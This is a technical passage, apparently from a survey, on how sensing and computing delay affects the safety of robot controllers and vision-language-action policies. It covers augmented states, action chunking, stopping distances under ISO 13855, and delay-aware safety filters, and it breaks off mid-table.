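The RTX 3080 figure comes from *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026). The OpenVLA figure comes from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) and is for a version that OpenVLA's developers had optimised for speed. Lu, Liu and colleagues measured the other four in *FASTER* (2026). Their figures include network time but not the camera's exposure or the motors' response, so the full delay is longer. A good wired network adds little, about 13 ms for an earlier version of π0.5. A robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels 30 cm in the 303 ms that π0.5 needs on the cheapest of these processors.

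### The augmented state

Delay breaks the Markov property because the last observed state no longer determines what is likely to happen next. Suppose the latest sensor readings from two carts are 0.2 s old, and both show a cart 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. One cart has braked since then and the other has accelerated, but a policy that receives only these readings can't tell them apart.

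The standard solution is to give the policy the actions as well. With a delay of two steps, the augmented state is

xₜ = (sₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁).

At the next step, the controller sends a new action aₜ and receives the reading sₜ₋₁. The new reading follows the machine's ordinary transition probability, P(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₂), and the list of actions drops aₜ₋₂ and adds aₜ. The next augmented state therefore depends only on the present one and the new action, which is the Markov property. The reward is the average of r(sₜ, aₜ) over the states the machine might be in now, and the safety cost is averaged in the same way.

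Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved that such a reduction works for constant delays and also for random ones. The process without delay differs from the original only in the size of its state space. For a constant delay of d steps, that size is

|S| × |A|^d,

because each of the d actions in the list could be any of the |A| available ones. The grid that Cano Córdoba and colleagues used for two cars at an intersection has about 1.1 million states. With five possible actions and a delay of four steps, the augmented version has about 690 million.

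The growth of the augmented state space affects planning more than learning. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward lost during learning need not grow exponentially with the delay, because the program only has to learn the original one-step transitions and, if the delay is random, how the delay behaves. The rest of the augmented state is a list that shifts in a known way. But even with a perfect model, finding the best policy for a constant delay is NP-hard in general, and their algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the delay in the worst case. A neural network's input grows by only one action per step of delay, but Lee and colleagues note that training on augmented states is often very slow.

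### When late observations and late actions are equivalent

A two-step delay leaves the cart's controller with the same information whether the delay is in the sensor readings or the motors. If the readings arrive two steps late and the motors respond immediately, the controller chooses the action for step 10 knowing the state at step 8 and the actions from steps 8 and 9. If the readings arrive immediately and the motors respond two steps late, the controller has to choose the action for step 10 at step 8, when it knows the state at step 8 and the actions already queued for steps 8 and 9.

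Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's 2003 results imply this equivalence between observation and action delay for a single controller, and the thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the two delays can be summed. A robot with readings three steps late and motors two steps late has the same problem as one with readings five steps late. Sintes and colleagues note that the 2003 proof assumes an unlimited time horizon and costs that arrive later than the observations or actions. They prove a stronger version for any time horizon, in which corresponding policies produce the same sequences of states and actions with the same probabilities, so the exit probability is also the same.

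The proof requires the motors to execute queued actions in the order the controller sent them, and the first few actions to be based on the same information in both cases. A robot that stands still until its first command arrives usually breaks the second condition, because the policy didn't choose to stand still. When several robots work together, each needs its full history of observations and actions. The short augmented state is enough only if the robots don't affect each other's motion. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor, neither can predict its own position from its own commands.

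The equivalence also doesn't extend to training. When motors respond late, a standard learning algorithm pairs each new action with the reward from an action it chose several steps earlier. If the cart accelerates into the wall just after the controller has sent a braking command, the algorithm attributes the crash to the braking command. Sintes and colleagues correct this by postponing each update until the action has taken effect.

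### Two steps without noise, and two steps with it

Suppose the cart's readings arrive two steps, or 0.2 s, late. The latest reading shows the cart 1.5 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s, and the controller has commanded it to coast since then. Without noise, the cart has kept that speed and moved 0.2 m in each step, so it is now 1.1 m from the wall. Its h, the distance minus speed²/4, is 0.10 m. The controller can calculate this from the old reading and its own commands, so it can choose the same action it would have chosen with a current reading.

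Now suppose a bump at the end of each step raises or lowers the speed by 0.1 m/s, with equal probability. The reading and the commands are the same as before, but the cart could be in any of four states, each with 25% probability.

| First bump | Second bump | Distance | Speed | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Faster | 1.09 m | 2.2 m/s | −0.12 m |
| Faster | Slower | 1.09 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.09 m |
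| Slower | Faster | 1.11 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.11 m |
| Slower | Slower | 1.11 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.30 m |

In the first row, the brakes can no longer stop the cart before the wall. Without the delay, the controller would have detected the effect of the first bump and could have braked fully during the second step. After the same two bumps, the cart would have been 1.10 m from the wall, moving at 2.0 m/s, and could still have stopped with 10 cm to spare.

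A better model or a faster computer can't recover this information, because neither the old reading nor the commands depend on the bumps. The readings that show their effect will arrive, but two steps late, and by then there will have been two more bumps. The most the controller can calculate is a probability for each possible present state:

b(sₜ) = Σ P(sₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) P(s′ | sₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₂), summed over every possible intermediate state s′.

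This distribution is often called the belief. In the version without noise, it puts all the probability on one state.

Chen and colleagues use the belief to limit how much reward the best possible policy loses because of delay. The main term at each step is

E[maxₐ r(s, a)] − maxₐ E[r(s, a)],

where the average is over the belief. The first part is the reward from choosing the best action for each possible state separately, and the second is the reward from the best single action for all of them. The cart has to choose one braking force for all four rows of the table, although full braking is more than the last row needs and not enough for the first. A further term accounts for delay changing which states the machine visits. If the motion is deterministic and the controller knows where the machine started, both terms are zero.

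If the controller doesn't know the starting state, delay can lower the reward even without noise, because no reading arrives during the first d steps. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the machine starts in one of two states at random and stays there until the only step with a reward, which the controller earns by choosing the right action for that state. If the first reading arrives in time for this step, the delay doesn't lower the reward, but if it arrives one step later, the controller has to guess and is wrong half the time.

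They also simulated a chain of 20 states in which the controller earned rewards in the middle two. Each move went the likelier way 99% of the time in one version and 80% of the time in a noisier one. With one step of delay, the best policy lost about four times as much reward in the noisier version as in the other, and with three or four steps it lost about one and a half times as much. But even in the 99% version, the loss was more than a hundred times larger with three steps of delay than with one, so a nearly deterministic machine can still lose a lot of reward.

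If the sensors are noisy, the old state is uncertain too. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (Bander and White, 1999) shows that the controller needs the probability distribution of the old state, plus the actions taken since. The paper also proves that shortening the delay never makes the best achievable result worse, and that as the delay grows, the problem approaches one with no observations. The standard deviation of the cart's speed due to bumps is 0.14 m/s after two steps and 1 m/s after 100. The next section covers the extra safety margin this requires.

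Deterministic motion helps only if the controller predicts it correctly. A fixed model error, such as the cart's weak brakes in the first section, makes every prediction that involves braking wrong in the same direction. The simulations of Liu and Thapa Magar suggest that a similar problem affects learned policies. They used π0.5 to control a robot arm at a table and counted an episode as unsafe if the arm knocked another object more than 2 cm or pressed too hard on something. From the camera angle used in training, 400 ms of delay raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera rotated 60°, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. The physics was the same in both cases, but the policy's actions were less reliable from the unfamiliar angle.

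### When the controller doesn't know the delay

If the delay varies but its current value is always available to the controller, the augmented state still works. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) includes in that state the current observation delay, the current action delay and the last K actions, where K is the longest possible total delay.

The controller often can't know the action delay. Wikman and colleagues point out that the cause may arise after the controller chooses the action, such as a burst of network traffic that holds up the command on its way to the motors. This creates uncertainty even when there are no bumps and the cart responds predictably. Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s when its controller sends a command for full braking, which takes either 0.1 or 0.2 s to arrive. After 0.3 s, the speed is 1.6 m/s in the first case and 1.8 m/s in the second. The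 controller can't tell which speed is correct until a newer reading arrives.

Feedback from the robot reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In Wikman and colleagues' design, each observation includes the robot's current queue of actions and the delay of the message they came from. But other commands may still be on their way, and the controller doesn't know when they will arrive. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller doesn't see the full state. To handle this, the controller sends a table of actions with a different row for each possible arrival time, and the robot picks the row once the command arrives. Wikman and colleagues also built a learning algorithm on this scheme.

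A simpler approach is to make every delay equal to the longest one. Lee and colleagues do this by holding each reading until it reaches the maximum age. In their simulations, this performed almost the same as a constant delay of that length, as their proof predicts. The controller receives readings in order and at a known age. But if most readings take 20 ms and a few take 200 ms, it receives all of them 200 ms late. This does little harm on a predictable machine, but on a noisy one the controller loses recent information about the disturbances. The method also requires a maximum delay, which a network that sometimes loses messages doesn't have. Wikman and colleagues recorded delays on a real Wi-Fi network and found that they weren't independent over time, so a designer can't assume that one slow message is unrelated to the next.

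### Action age

Many VLAs output a block of future actions, called an action chunk, for each observation. The robot executes some of these actions and then switches to a newer chunk. The number it executes from each chunk is the execution horizon, which *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* puts at around half the chunk in typical systems.

Liu and Thapa Magar define action age as the time between the observation an action is based on and the moment the robot executes it. Their simulated robot acts 20 times a second and executes ten actions from each chunk. Even if π0.5 needed no time to compute, the robot would execute the first action immediately and the tenth 450 ms later, both based on the same image. Inference delay adds to the age of every action. π0.5 takes 221 ms on an RTX 3080, which rounds up to five control steps, so the actions would be between 250 and 700 ms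 old.

A slow model also forces the robot to use more of each chunk. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) shows that if the execution horizon is shorter than the delay, the robot runs out of actions while it waits for the next chunk. With π0.5 on an RTX 4060 and a robot that acts 30 times a second, the horizon must be at least ten actions, or 333 ms. If someone's hand enters the robot's view just before an observation, the robot can respond after 303 ms. If it enters just afterwards, it appears only in the next observation, and the response takes 637 ms. Lu and colleagues calculate an average of 470 ms, assuming the event is equally likely at any moment.

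In that calculation, the robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk. If the robot stops and waits instead, the average rises to 622 ms and the worst case to 940 ms. Lu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm at table tennis, and the stop-and-wait version failed to respond to the ball.

An old action may still be right if nothing unexpected happens, because the model chose the tenth action for the situation it expected 450 ms later. But a chunk executed without new observations can't account for a hand that enters the scene after the image was taken.

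Running inference in the background also creates a timing error. *VLASH* (2025) describes how a chunk planned for one interval starts only after the model finishes computing, when the robot has moved from the position used for planning. The method therefore predicts the robot's new position by adding the actions it will execute in the meantime to its last known position, and gives the model this prediction. This is the cart calculation without noise, and it works for the robot's own joints if they follow commands closely. It can't update the camera image, which still shows people and loose objects in their earlier positions. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) analyses methods that generate each new chunk from an old observation and the actions the robot has already committed to, which is the same information as an augmented state.

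Shorter execution horizons let the robot act on more recent observations, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes that they require more computing and more frequent switches between chunks. The new chunk may not continue the old one's movement, so a careless switch can cause a sudden, very high acceleration. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) adjusts the horizon during the task, so the robot executes fewer actions from each chunk while grasping or placing an object.

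## Why late intervention costs more in a noisy system

A controller with a delay has to start reacting further from danger. On a predictable machine, the extra distance is how far the machine travels during the delay. If the machine is noisy, the controller also needs room for movement it can't predict.

During a delay of τ seconds, random disturbances move the machine by an unknown amount that tends to grow with τ. The controller therefore needs a safety margin large enough to cover this movement. Harm begins only when the margin runs out, so a disturbance and a delay that are each harmless alone can cause a crash together.

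How fast the uncertainty grows depends on the machine. The claim that harm begins suddenly holds well for collisions with walls and people, but not for damage that builds up gradually, such as gearbox wear.

### The distance needed to stop

Suppose a machine moves towards an obstacle at speed v, can brake at b, and responds after a delay τ. The distance it needs is

D = vτ + v²/(2b) + z s(τ).

The stopping distance to allow for is the travel during the delay, plus the braking distance, plus a noise allowance of z·s(τ). Here s(τ) is the standard deviation of the error that disturbances during the delay add to the predicted stopping point, and z is the number of standard deviations the designer chooses to cover. With Gaussian noise and z = 3, the machine overshoots this distance about once in 700 stops.

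The cart from the earlier sections is coasting towards the wall at 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 2 m/s². Bumps change its speed at the end of each 0.1 s step, and these changes are now Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. At this speed, an extra 0.1 m/s lengthens the braking distance by about 10 cm.

| Delay | Travel during delay | Braking | Noise allowance (z = 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
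| 0 ms | 0 m | 1.00 m | 0 m | 1.00 m |
| 100 ms | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 0.30 m | 1.50 m |
| 200 ms | 0.40 m | 1.00 m | 0.45 m | 1.85 m |
| 400 ms | 0.80 m | 1.00 m | 0.69 m | 2.49 m |

If the cart can't have more distance to stop, it has to go more slowly. With 1.5 m available, it could travel at up to 2.45 m/s with no delay. A delay of 400 ms lowers that limit to 1.78 m/s without noise and about 1.35 m/s with noise.

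The formula leaves out bumps during braking. A controller that is braking gently can correct for them by braking harder, but one that is already braking at full force can't.

The noise allowance in the table grows more slowly than the delay. The first 100 ms adds 30 cm, while going from 200 to 400 ms adds only about 25 cm. Late intervention carries a steep penalty when the delay increases but the margin stays the same.

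### The rule for guarding machines

Factories already use a similar calculation. ISO 13855 is the international standard for how far a light curtain or similar sensor must be from a dangerous machine, so that the machine stops before anyone who triggers the sensor can reach it. The current edition is the third, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the 2010 edition. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the main formula as

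S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

K is a person's approach speed, either 1.6 m/s for walking or 2 m/s for a moving arm. T is the total response time, which includes the sensor, the control system, the machine's stopping time, and a tolerance. D_DS is how far a hand can get past the sensor before triggering it. Z is extra distance to allow for problems such as measurement error and weakening brakes, so it is closest to the noise allowance.

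The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards people. The required distance then includes S_M, the distance the machine itself travels. If the machine doesn't speed up before braking, this is

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m²,

where v₀ is its starting speed, d its deceleration and t_m its braking time. For the cart with a 200 ms delay, T is 1.2 s and S_M is 1.4 m, the same as the travel and braking distances in the table. Someone walking towards the cart covers another 1.92 m in that time, so the two must be at least 3.32 m apart, before adding D_DS and Z. Another 200 ms of delay would add 0.72 m, because both the cart and the person keep moving.

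The ISO standard accounts for uncertainty about people by using fixed approach speeds instead of a probability distribution. It excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. A home robot would often encounter conditions outside these limits.

Response time is also harder to establish for a neural network than for a light curtain. Pilz explains that a designer who measures T takes the highest of ten measurements. If a robot's computer stalls on one stop in a hundred, ten measurements have a 90% chance of missing the stall. ISO defines a safeguard's response time as a maximum that includes tolerances, so a designer would need better evidence than ten ordinary runs.

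The standard also defines speed and separation control, in which a machine slows down or changes its path to keep its distance from a detected person. A safety filter works in much the same way and needs the same information about response time.

### Random motion with a fixed margin

The simplest noisy system is a random walk, in which a machine's position changes by independent random amounts. Let σ be the size of the noise, so that after τ seconds the position has a standard deviation of σ√τ. If the machine starts a distance m from the edge of its safe set, the probability that it reaches the edge before the controller can respond is

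P = 2Φ(−m/(σ√τ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The factor of 2 accounts for paths that cross the edge and come back. Once a path reaches the edge, it is equally likely to end up on either side, so for every path that ends outside, there is another that went out and returned.

The table below gives the probabilities for a margin of 0.2 m and noise of 0.3 m per square-root second. The last column gives the margin that would limit the probability to 1%.

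| Delay | Chance of reaching the edge | Margin for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.3% | 0.17 m |
| 100 ms | 3.5% | 0.24 m |
| 200 ms | 14% | 0.35 m |
| 400 ms | 29% | 0.49 m |
| 800 ms | 46% | 0.69 m |

Doubling the delay from 50 to 100 ms makes an exit about 12 times as likely, but only 7 cm of extra margin brings the probability back to 1%. Past 200 ms the probability rises less steeply because the margin is already too small to help much. These figures are for a single delay that begins 0.2 m from the edge. A machine that often works this close to the edge would be much more likely to fail over an hour.

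The exit probability depends on noise and delay only through σ²τ, so halving the noise has the same effect as cutting the delay to a quarter. The effect of a longer delay therefore also depends on the noise. Increasing the delay from 100 to 400 ms adds 26 percentage points to the exit probability when σ is 0.3, but only 3.5 points when σ is 0.15.

A random walk is a pessimistic model of a heavy machine over short periods, because bumps change the cart's speed and its position changes only gradually as a result. The standard deviation of its position grows in proportion to τ^1.5, from about 6 mm after 100 ms to 46 mm after 400 ms. This is smaller than in the random walk, but it grows eightfold when the delay grows fourfold, whereas the random walk's standard deviation doubles. Uncertainty about the cart's speed is usually a larger problem, because it makes the braking distance uncertain.

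### When errors grow by themselves

Some machines amplify small errors. A standing humanoid that leans slightly forward will lean further unless it does something about it. The simplest model is

dx = (ax + u) dt + σ dW,

where u is the control, W is Brownian motion and a is the growth rate of an error. A pole with its weight 1.1 m above the ground falls with a growth rate of about 3 per second, so in 400 ms without correction its lean more than triples.

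Velho, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Mean-Covariance Steering of a Linear Stochastic System with Input Delay*, prove that noise and delay together put a lower limit on the variance of such a system. They split the present state into two parts. One is the prediction that the controller could have made τ seconds ago, from the state at that time and the commands already on their way. The other is the accumulated effect of the noise since then. That noise is independent of everything the controller knew when it chose the commands now taking effect, so no choice of commands could have cancelled it. The two variances add, and the total can't be lower than

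σ²(e^(2aτ) − 1)/(2a).

They also prove that a controller can get arbitrarily close to this limit, at least for linear systems with no bound on the control. Real motors have such a bound, so a real machine may do worse.

When a is 3 per second, the variance limit rises about twelvefold as the delay grows from 100 to 400 ms, compared with fourfold for a random walk. For σ = 0.3, the table gives the smallest possible standard deviation and the lowest possible chance that the system is outside the range −0.2 to 0.2 m at a given moment.

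| Growth rate | Standard deviation, 100 ms | Standard deviation, 400 ms | Chance outside, 100 ms | Chance outside, 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per second (unstable) | 0.11 m | 0.39 m | 7% | 61% |
| 0 (random walk) | 0.09 m | 0.19 m | 3.5% | 29% |
| −3 per second (stable) | 0.08 m | 0.12 m | 1.5% | 9% |

In the stable case, errors shrink without any control. The limit then levels off at 0.12 m however long the delay gets.

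A controller can easily do worse than these limits. According to *The role of communication delays in the optimal control* (2025), a controller that simply multiplies the last reading by a constant can stabilise an unstable system only if the growth rate times the delay is below 1. At a growth rate of 3 per second, the delay must be below 333 ms. With a delay of 400 ms, the machine falls over even without noise. A controller can avoid this limit by predicting the present state from the commands it has sent, which are also in the augmented state, but it still can't remove the variance.

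### A robot arm with a delayed policy and a rotated camera

The random-walk calculation predicts that delay should do more damage when something else has already used up part of the margin. Liu and Thapa Magar tested this on π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the previous section. In simulation, the robot arm had to pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate, in ten versions of the task. They ran the same 200 episodes under each of the 20 combinations of four camera angles and five delays, for a total of 4,000. Matching episodes had the same starting positions and random numbers inside the policy.

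An episode counted as a violation if the arm knocked another object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 newtons. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Camera rotation | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 30° | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| 45° | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
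| 60° | 21.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 37.5 | 58.5 |

To measure how much worse the combination is than its parts, they use the interaction contrast

I = R(E, C) − R(E, 0) − R(0, C) + R(0, 0),

where R is the violation rate, E is the camera rotation and C is the delay. If the two effects simply add up, I is zero. For 60° and 400 ms it is 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. In other words, the delay added 3.5 points from the normal camera angle and 37 points from the rotated one.

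In one episode, the arm did its job safely with the delay alone and with the 60° rotation alone. With both, it swept across the table, knocked a second bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

The interaction also appears at more ordinary delays. It was 16.5 points with a 60° rotation and a 200 ms delay, which is slightly shorter than π0.5 takes on an RTX 3080. It was clearly above zero in all six conditions with a rotation of at least 45° and a delay of at least 100 ms. At 60° and 400 ms, it was positive in all ten versions of the task. At 30° it was small, and a 50 ms delay came with slightly fewer violations, probably by chance.

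Liu and Thapa Magar explain the result with a threshold. Suppose each episode has some unknown margin M, the camera rotation uses up an amount u_E, and the delay uses up u_C. The episode becomes unsafe when u_E + u_C exceeds M. If F(u) is the probability that M is less than u, then

I = [F(u_E + u_C) − F(u_C)] − [F(u_E) − F(0)].

This is zero or more whenever F is convex over that range, meaning it gets steeper as u grows. For example, suppose the margins are Gaussian with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the rotation and the delay each use up 4 cm. Either one alone makes 2.3% of episodes unsafe. Together they use up 8 cm and make 25% unsafe.

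F can't keep getting steeper, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the rotation and the delay each used up 12 cm, either one alone would make 75% of episodes unsafe. The other could then add at most 25 percentage points, so the interaction would be negative. The argument therefore applies to machines that are fairly safe to begin with, which are the ones people would want to deploy.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because nobody measured how much margin the rotation or the delay used up. The policy may make more mistakes from an unfamiliar angle, and the delay may slow each correction. Those two effects would multiply even without a threshold. Episode length may also contribute, because an episode ended when the robot succeeded or after 14 seconds. At 60°, the 400 ms delay cut the success rate from 57.5% to 6%, so the arm spent much more time moving around the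 table. But longer episodes can't easily explain why the share of failed episodes with a violation rose from 44% to 62%, since all failed episodes lasted the full 14 seconds.

The policy's successive action chunks also disagreed with each other about twice as much with the camera rotated to 60° as at 0°. Within a single camera angle, though, the episodes with the most disagreement weren't the ones that delay harmed most, so a monitor couldn't rely on disagreement alone to decide when a delay is dangerous.

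The study covers one policy and one set of tasks. The simulator paused while the model computed, and the program imitated delay by giving the policy old observations. Within each condition, these observations were always the same age, whereas real delays vary. Liu and Thapa Magar leave tests on real hardware to future work. The policy's fine-tuning data had one camera position and no delay, so training on more varied data would probably reduce both effects.

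A rotated camera is also a fixed error in perception, whereas the random walk describes random motion. Nothing on the simulated table moved by itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test how fast uncertainty grows in a noisy system, though it supports the claim that separate problems can use up a shared margin. The proof by Velho and colleagues is better evidence of how fast uncertainty grows, within its assumptions.

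### When waiting does little harm

With the normal camera angle, delays of up to 200 ms made no clear difference to violations. The bowl doesn't move, so a picture from 200 ms ago still shows its correct position.

How long a robot can wait depends on how long its opportunity to act lasts. In *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal*, Zhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 tasks that a robot has to complete within a limited time. Some tasks, such as attaching a handle before the glue dries, allow about 20 seconds, while catching a falling ruler allows 0.255 seconds. The researchers tested agents built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and decide what the robot should do.

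The agents scored between 36% and 63% when each decision's delay was less than 6% of the available time, and between 2% and 22% when it was 20% or more. The average score fell in all 18 tasks. These scores measure task completion, not safety, although several tasks involve preventing an accident.

If each decision takes 20% of the time allowed for a task, an agent that needs five decisions has no time left to move the arm. With their actual computing times, all the agents scored zero, including on the 20-second tasks. One model took an average of 12 to 131 seconds per decision, depending on the software around it. People controlling the same simulated arms remotely scored 85%.

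Another benchmark, *RoboDyna* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It tested three robot policies on moving objects, once with the simulator paused while the policy computed and once with it running. The delay changed the outcome of 5–12% of episodes, but some of these went from failure to success, and average success rates changed by at most 3%.

This probably doesn't show that delay is harmless around moving objects. Every policy succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, so delay couldn't lower the success rate much. The policies also acted for a long time on each observation. π0.5 executed 50 actions of 60 ms each before taking a new observation, so its last actions were based on information about three seconds old. Computing delay probably makes little difference when the information is already that old.

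### Thinking longer or acting sooner

In the discussion so far, delay has had no benefit, but a robot often takes longer because it is doing something useful, such as analysing an image more carefully. The extra computation can improve the decision, but it also means the robot acts on older information.

Ballotta, Schenato and Carlone (2020), in *From Sensor to Processing Networks*, work out the best compromise for the linear system above. They assume that processing a measurement for τ seconds reduces its noise variance to b/τ. The total error then has a part that falls with more processing and a part that grows with delay, and they prove that exactly one processing time minimises the total. For a random walk, it is

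τ = (b/(4σ²))^(1/3).

If the best processing time is 100 ms, doubling σ reduces it to 63 ms. Less processing is also better when the system changes faster, whether it is stable or unstable. But acting immediately on unprocessed data is bad too, because in this model the error for a random walk grows without bound as the processing time approaches zero.

The result changes if processing reduces the noise exponentially, to b e^(−γτ). Any processing is then worthwhile only if

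γ > 2√(σ²/b + a²).

For a system with a growth rate of 3 per second, γ has to be more than 6 per second, so the noise variance has to halve at least every 116 ms. If the algorithm improves more slowly than that, the controller should use the raw measurement. These results concern state estimation error. A neural network that chooses actions also has to balance a better answer against an older one, but its trade-off may be very different.

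*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) measured this trade-off for eight vision-language models, each guiding a simulated robot through city streets. In the hardest setting, the robot had 3.3 collisions per episode when the simulator paused while a model was computing its response, and 40.7 when the simulator kept running. The robots reached their destinations more than 90% of the time in both cases, so arrival rates alone would not have shown the difference.

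Most of these collisions happened while the robot stood still waiting for an answer. Real pedestrians usually walk around a stationary robot, so the total may overstate the danger. Collisions while the robot was moving also rose, from 3.3 to 6.4, which is consistent with the robot acting on old images. However, the prompt for the running simulator encouraged shorter moves, so timing wasn't the only thing that changed.

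Xu and colleagues then increased the models' reasoning effort, which wasn't worth the added delay in this test. Collisions while moving fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so the decisions may have improved a little, but collisions while waiting rose from 34.3 to 56.1. When one model, Fable, went from medium to higher effort, its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, and it gained only 19 cm of progress per decision.

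Extended reasoning can be worth the delay when the environment doesn't change in the meantime. *DIRECT* (2026) compared two versions of a language model, with and without extended reasoning, that broke instructions such as tidying a bookshelf into steps. In 44% of cases, the version without extended reasoning did at least as well in less than 2% of the time. Extended reasoning helped in the other 56%, and a robot tidying a bookshelf has time to plan because the books don't move.

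A robot should therefore vary how long it computes before acting. *ELASTIC* (2026) trains a policy to choose how much computation to use in each situation. On six tasks, this outperformed fixed amounts with the same average computation. On a real robot running π0.5, it improved performance and reduced computation time. *React When You Need To* (2026) similarly varies when the robot replans, triggering a new plan when the scene changes. Its robot moved objects past a person's hand that kept blocking the way. In the same paper, shortening the interval between plans wasn't enough when the target was moving.

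The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends training systems to make the best decision they can before a deadline, and testing them in an environment that keeps running while they decide. This seems right for safety, provided the deadline comes from the stopping-distance calculation and not from the model's typical speed.

Faster computing doesn't guarantee earlier action. When Zhan and colleagues made computation ten times faster, their simplest agent improved on 36% of the test cases and got worse on 17%. In one attempt to take an object from a conveyor belt, the agent saved 3.2 seconds of computing but spent 4.4 more seconds looking and moving before it closed the gripper. Some of the other declines may be due to chance, because the models' outputs vary from run to run.

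If a robot performs worse in real time, engineers need to know whether its decisions are late or just bad. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare a learned controller with the scripted program that taught it in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They also run the script with an added delay equal to the learned controller's. The drop in the script's performance when the delay is added measures the effect of lateness, and the remaining difference between the delayed script and the learned controller measures decision quality.

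In a shooting game on one computer, lateness reduced accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions reduced it by about as much. On another computer, lateness had no measurable effect, but worse decisions still reduced accuracy by 5.6 points, so a faster model would have helped little there. In a simulated conveyor belt task with a 400 ms deadline, the quality of the decision no longer mattered once the delay exceeded the deadline, because the object had already gone past.

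### Reacting too fast

Acting sooner can also be a mistake when the sensor is noisy. Suppose the cart's true h is steady at 10 cm, and its filter brakes whenever the measured h is below zero. If each measurement has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, 2.3% of them will be below zero. With ten measurements a second, the filter brakes unnecessarily about every 4.4 seconds.

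Averaging four measurements before each decision halves the error, and needless braking then happens about once every three and a half hours. However, the measurements are on average 150 ms old when the filter uses them. Averaging is probably still worthwhile if the cart is standing in an empty corridor, but a cart approaching a wall at 2 m/s moves 30 cm in that time.

Needless braking can also do harm. A cart that stops suddenly may only waste time, but a walking robot can fall if it stops mid-step.

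A strong reaction can also make the motion itself less stable. In a random walk where the controller pushes back at a speed of λ times the last reading, a larger λ always reduces the variance if there is no delay. *Optimal Network Topology of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Computation and Communication Latency* (2021) shows that with delay, the variance has a single minimum, so increasing λ beyond that point increases the variance. The controller may be correcting an error that has already gone, which creates a new one in the opposite direction.

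With σ = 0.3 and a delay of 400 ms, the best λ is about 1.85 per second, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23 m. Raising λ to 3.5 per second increases the standard deviation to 0.39 m, compared with 0.11 m at the same λ without delay. Above about 3.9 per second, the oscillations grow without limit.

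## Safety filters and shields designed for delay

An ordinary safety filter checks whether an action would be safe if it took effect immediately. If the action takes effect later, the filter needs to check it against the state the machine will be in by then. If the machine moves predictably and the delay is known, such a filter can give the same guarantee as one without delay. If the machine or its surroundings move unpredictably but within known limits, the filter can still guarantee safety by keeping a larger margin. For noise without limits, such as Gaussian noise, none of the methods below provides a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set. All tests of these methods were in simulation.

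### Checking an action against the predicted state

Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, describe a filter for machines whose commands take effect after a fixed, known delay τ:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t)) u(t − τ).

The filter stores the commands it sent during the last τ seconds. To check a new command, it starts from the measured state and runs the model forward through the stored commands. This gives the predicted state x_p, which is where the machine will be when the new command takes effect. The filter then applies the usual CBF condition there,

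ḣ(x_p, u) ≥ −α(h(x_p)),

and sends the permitted command closest to the policy's proposal. The policy can base its proposal on x_p too.

A new command changes the motion of the predicted state x_p immediately, so x_p follows the same equations as a machine without delay. The ordinary CBF theorem therefore guarantees that x_p stays in the safe set, and the real machine reaches each predicted state τ seconds later. However, the filter can't cancel commands it has already sent, so the proof has to assume that these keep the machine safe until the first new command takes effect.

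Their main example is an automated car following another car. According to Molnar and colleagues, passenger cars take about 0.5 to 1 second to respond to an acceleration command. The safety rule is that the automated car's speed, in metres per second, must stay below twice the gap in metres:

h = 2 × gap − speed, with α(h) = 3h.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s, 12 m behind a car going 18 m/s. The delay is one second, the automated car has been coasting for the past second, and we ignore air resistance. Now h is 4, and an ordinary filter would allow the automated car to accelerate at up to 8 m/s². But by the time a new command takes effect, the gap will be 10 m and h will be zero, so the predictor-based filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s².

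If someone had switched the filter on at a gap of 11 m, h would have been −2 when the filter's first command took effect. The commands already sent would have made the car unsafe by then, and no filter could have prevented it.

A filter that has been running all along brakes earlier and more gently. The table shows the gap at which each of three versions of the filter starts to brake, for the same two speeds.

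| Filter | Gap when braking starts |
|---|---|
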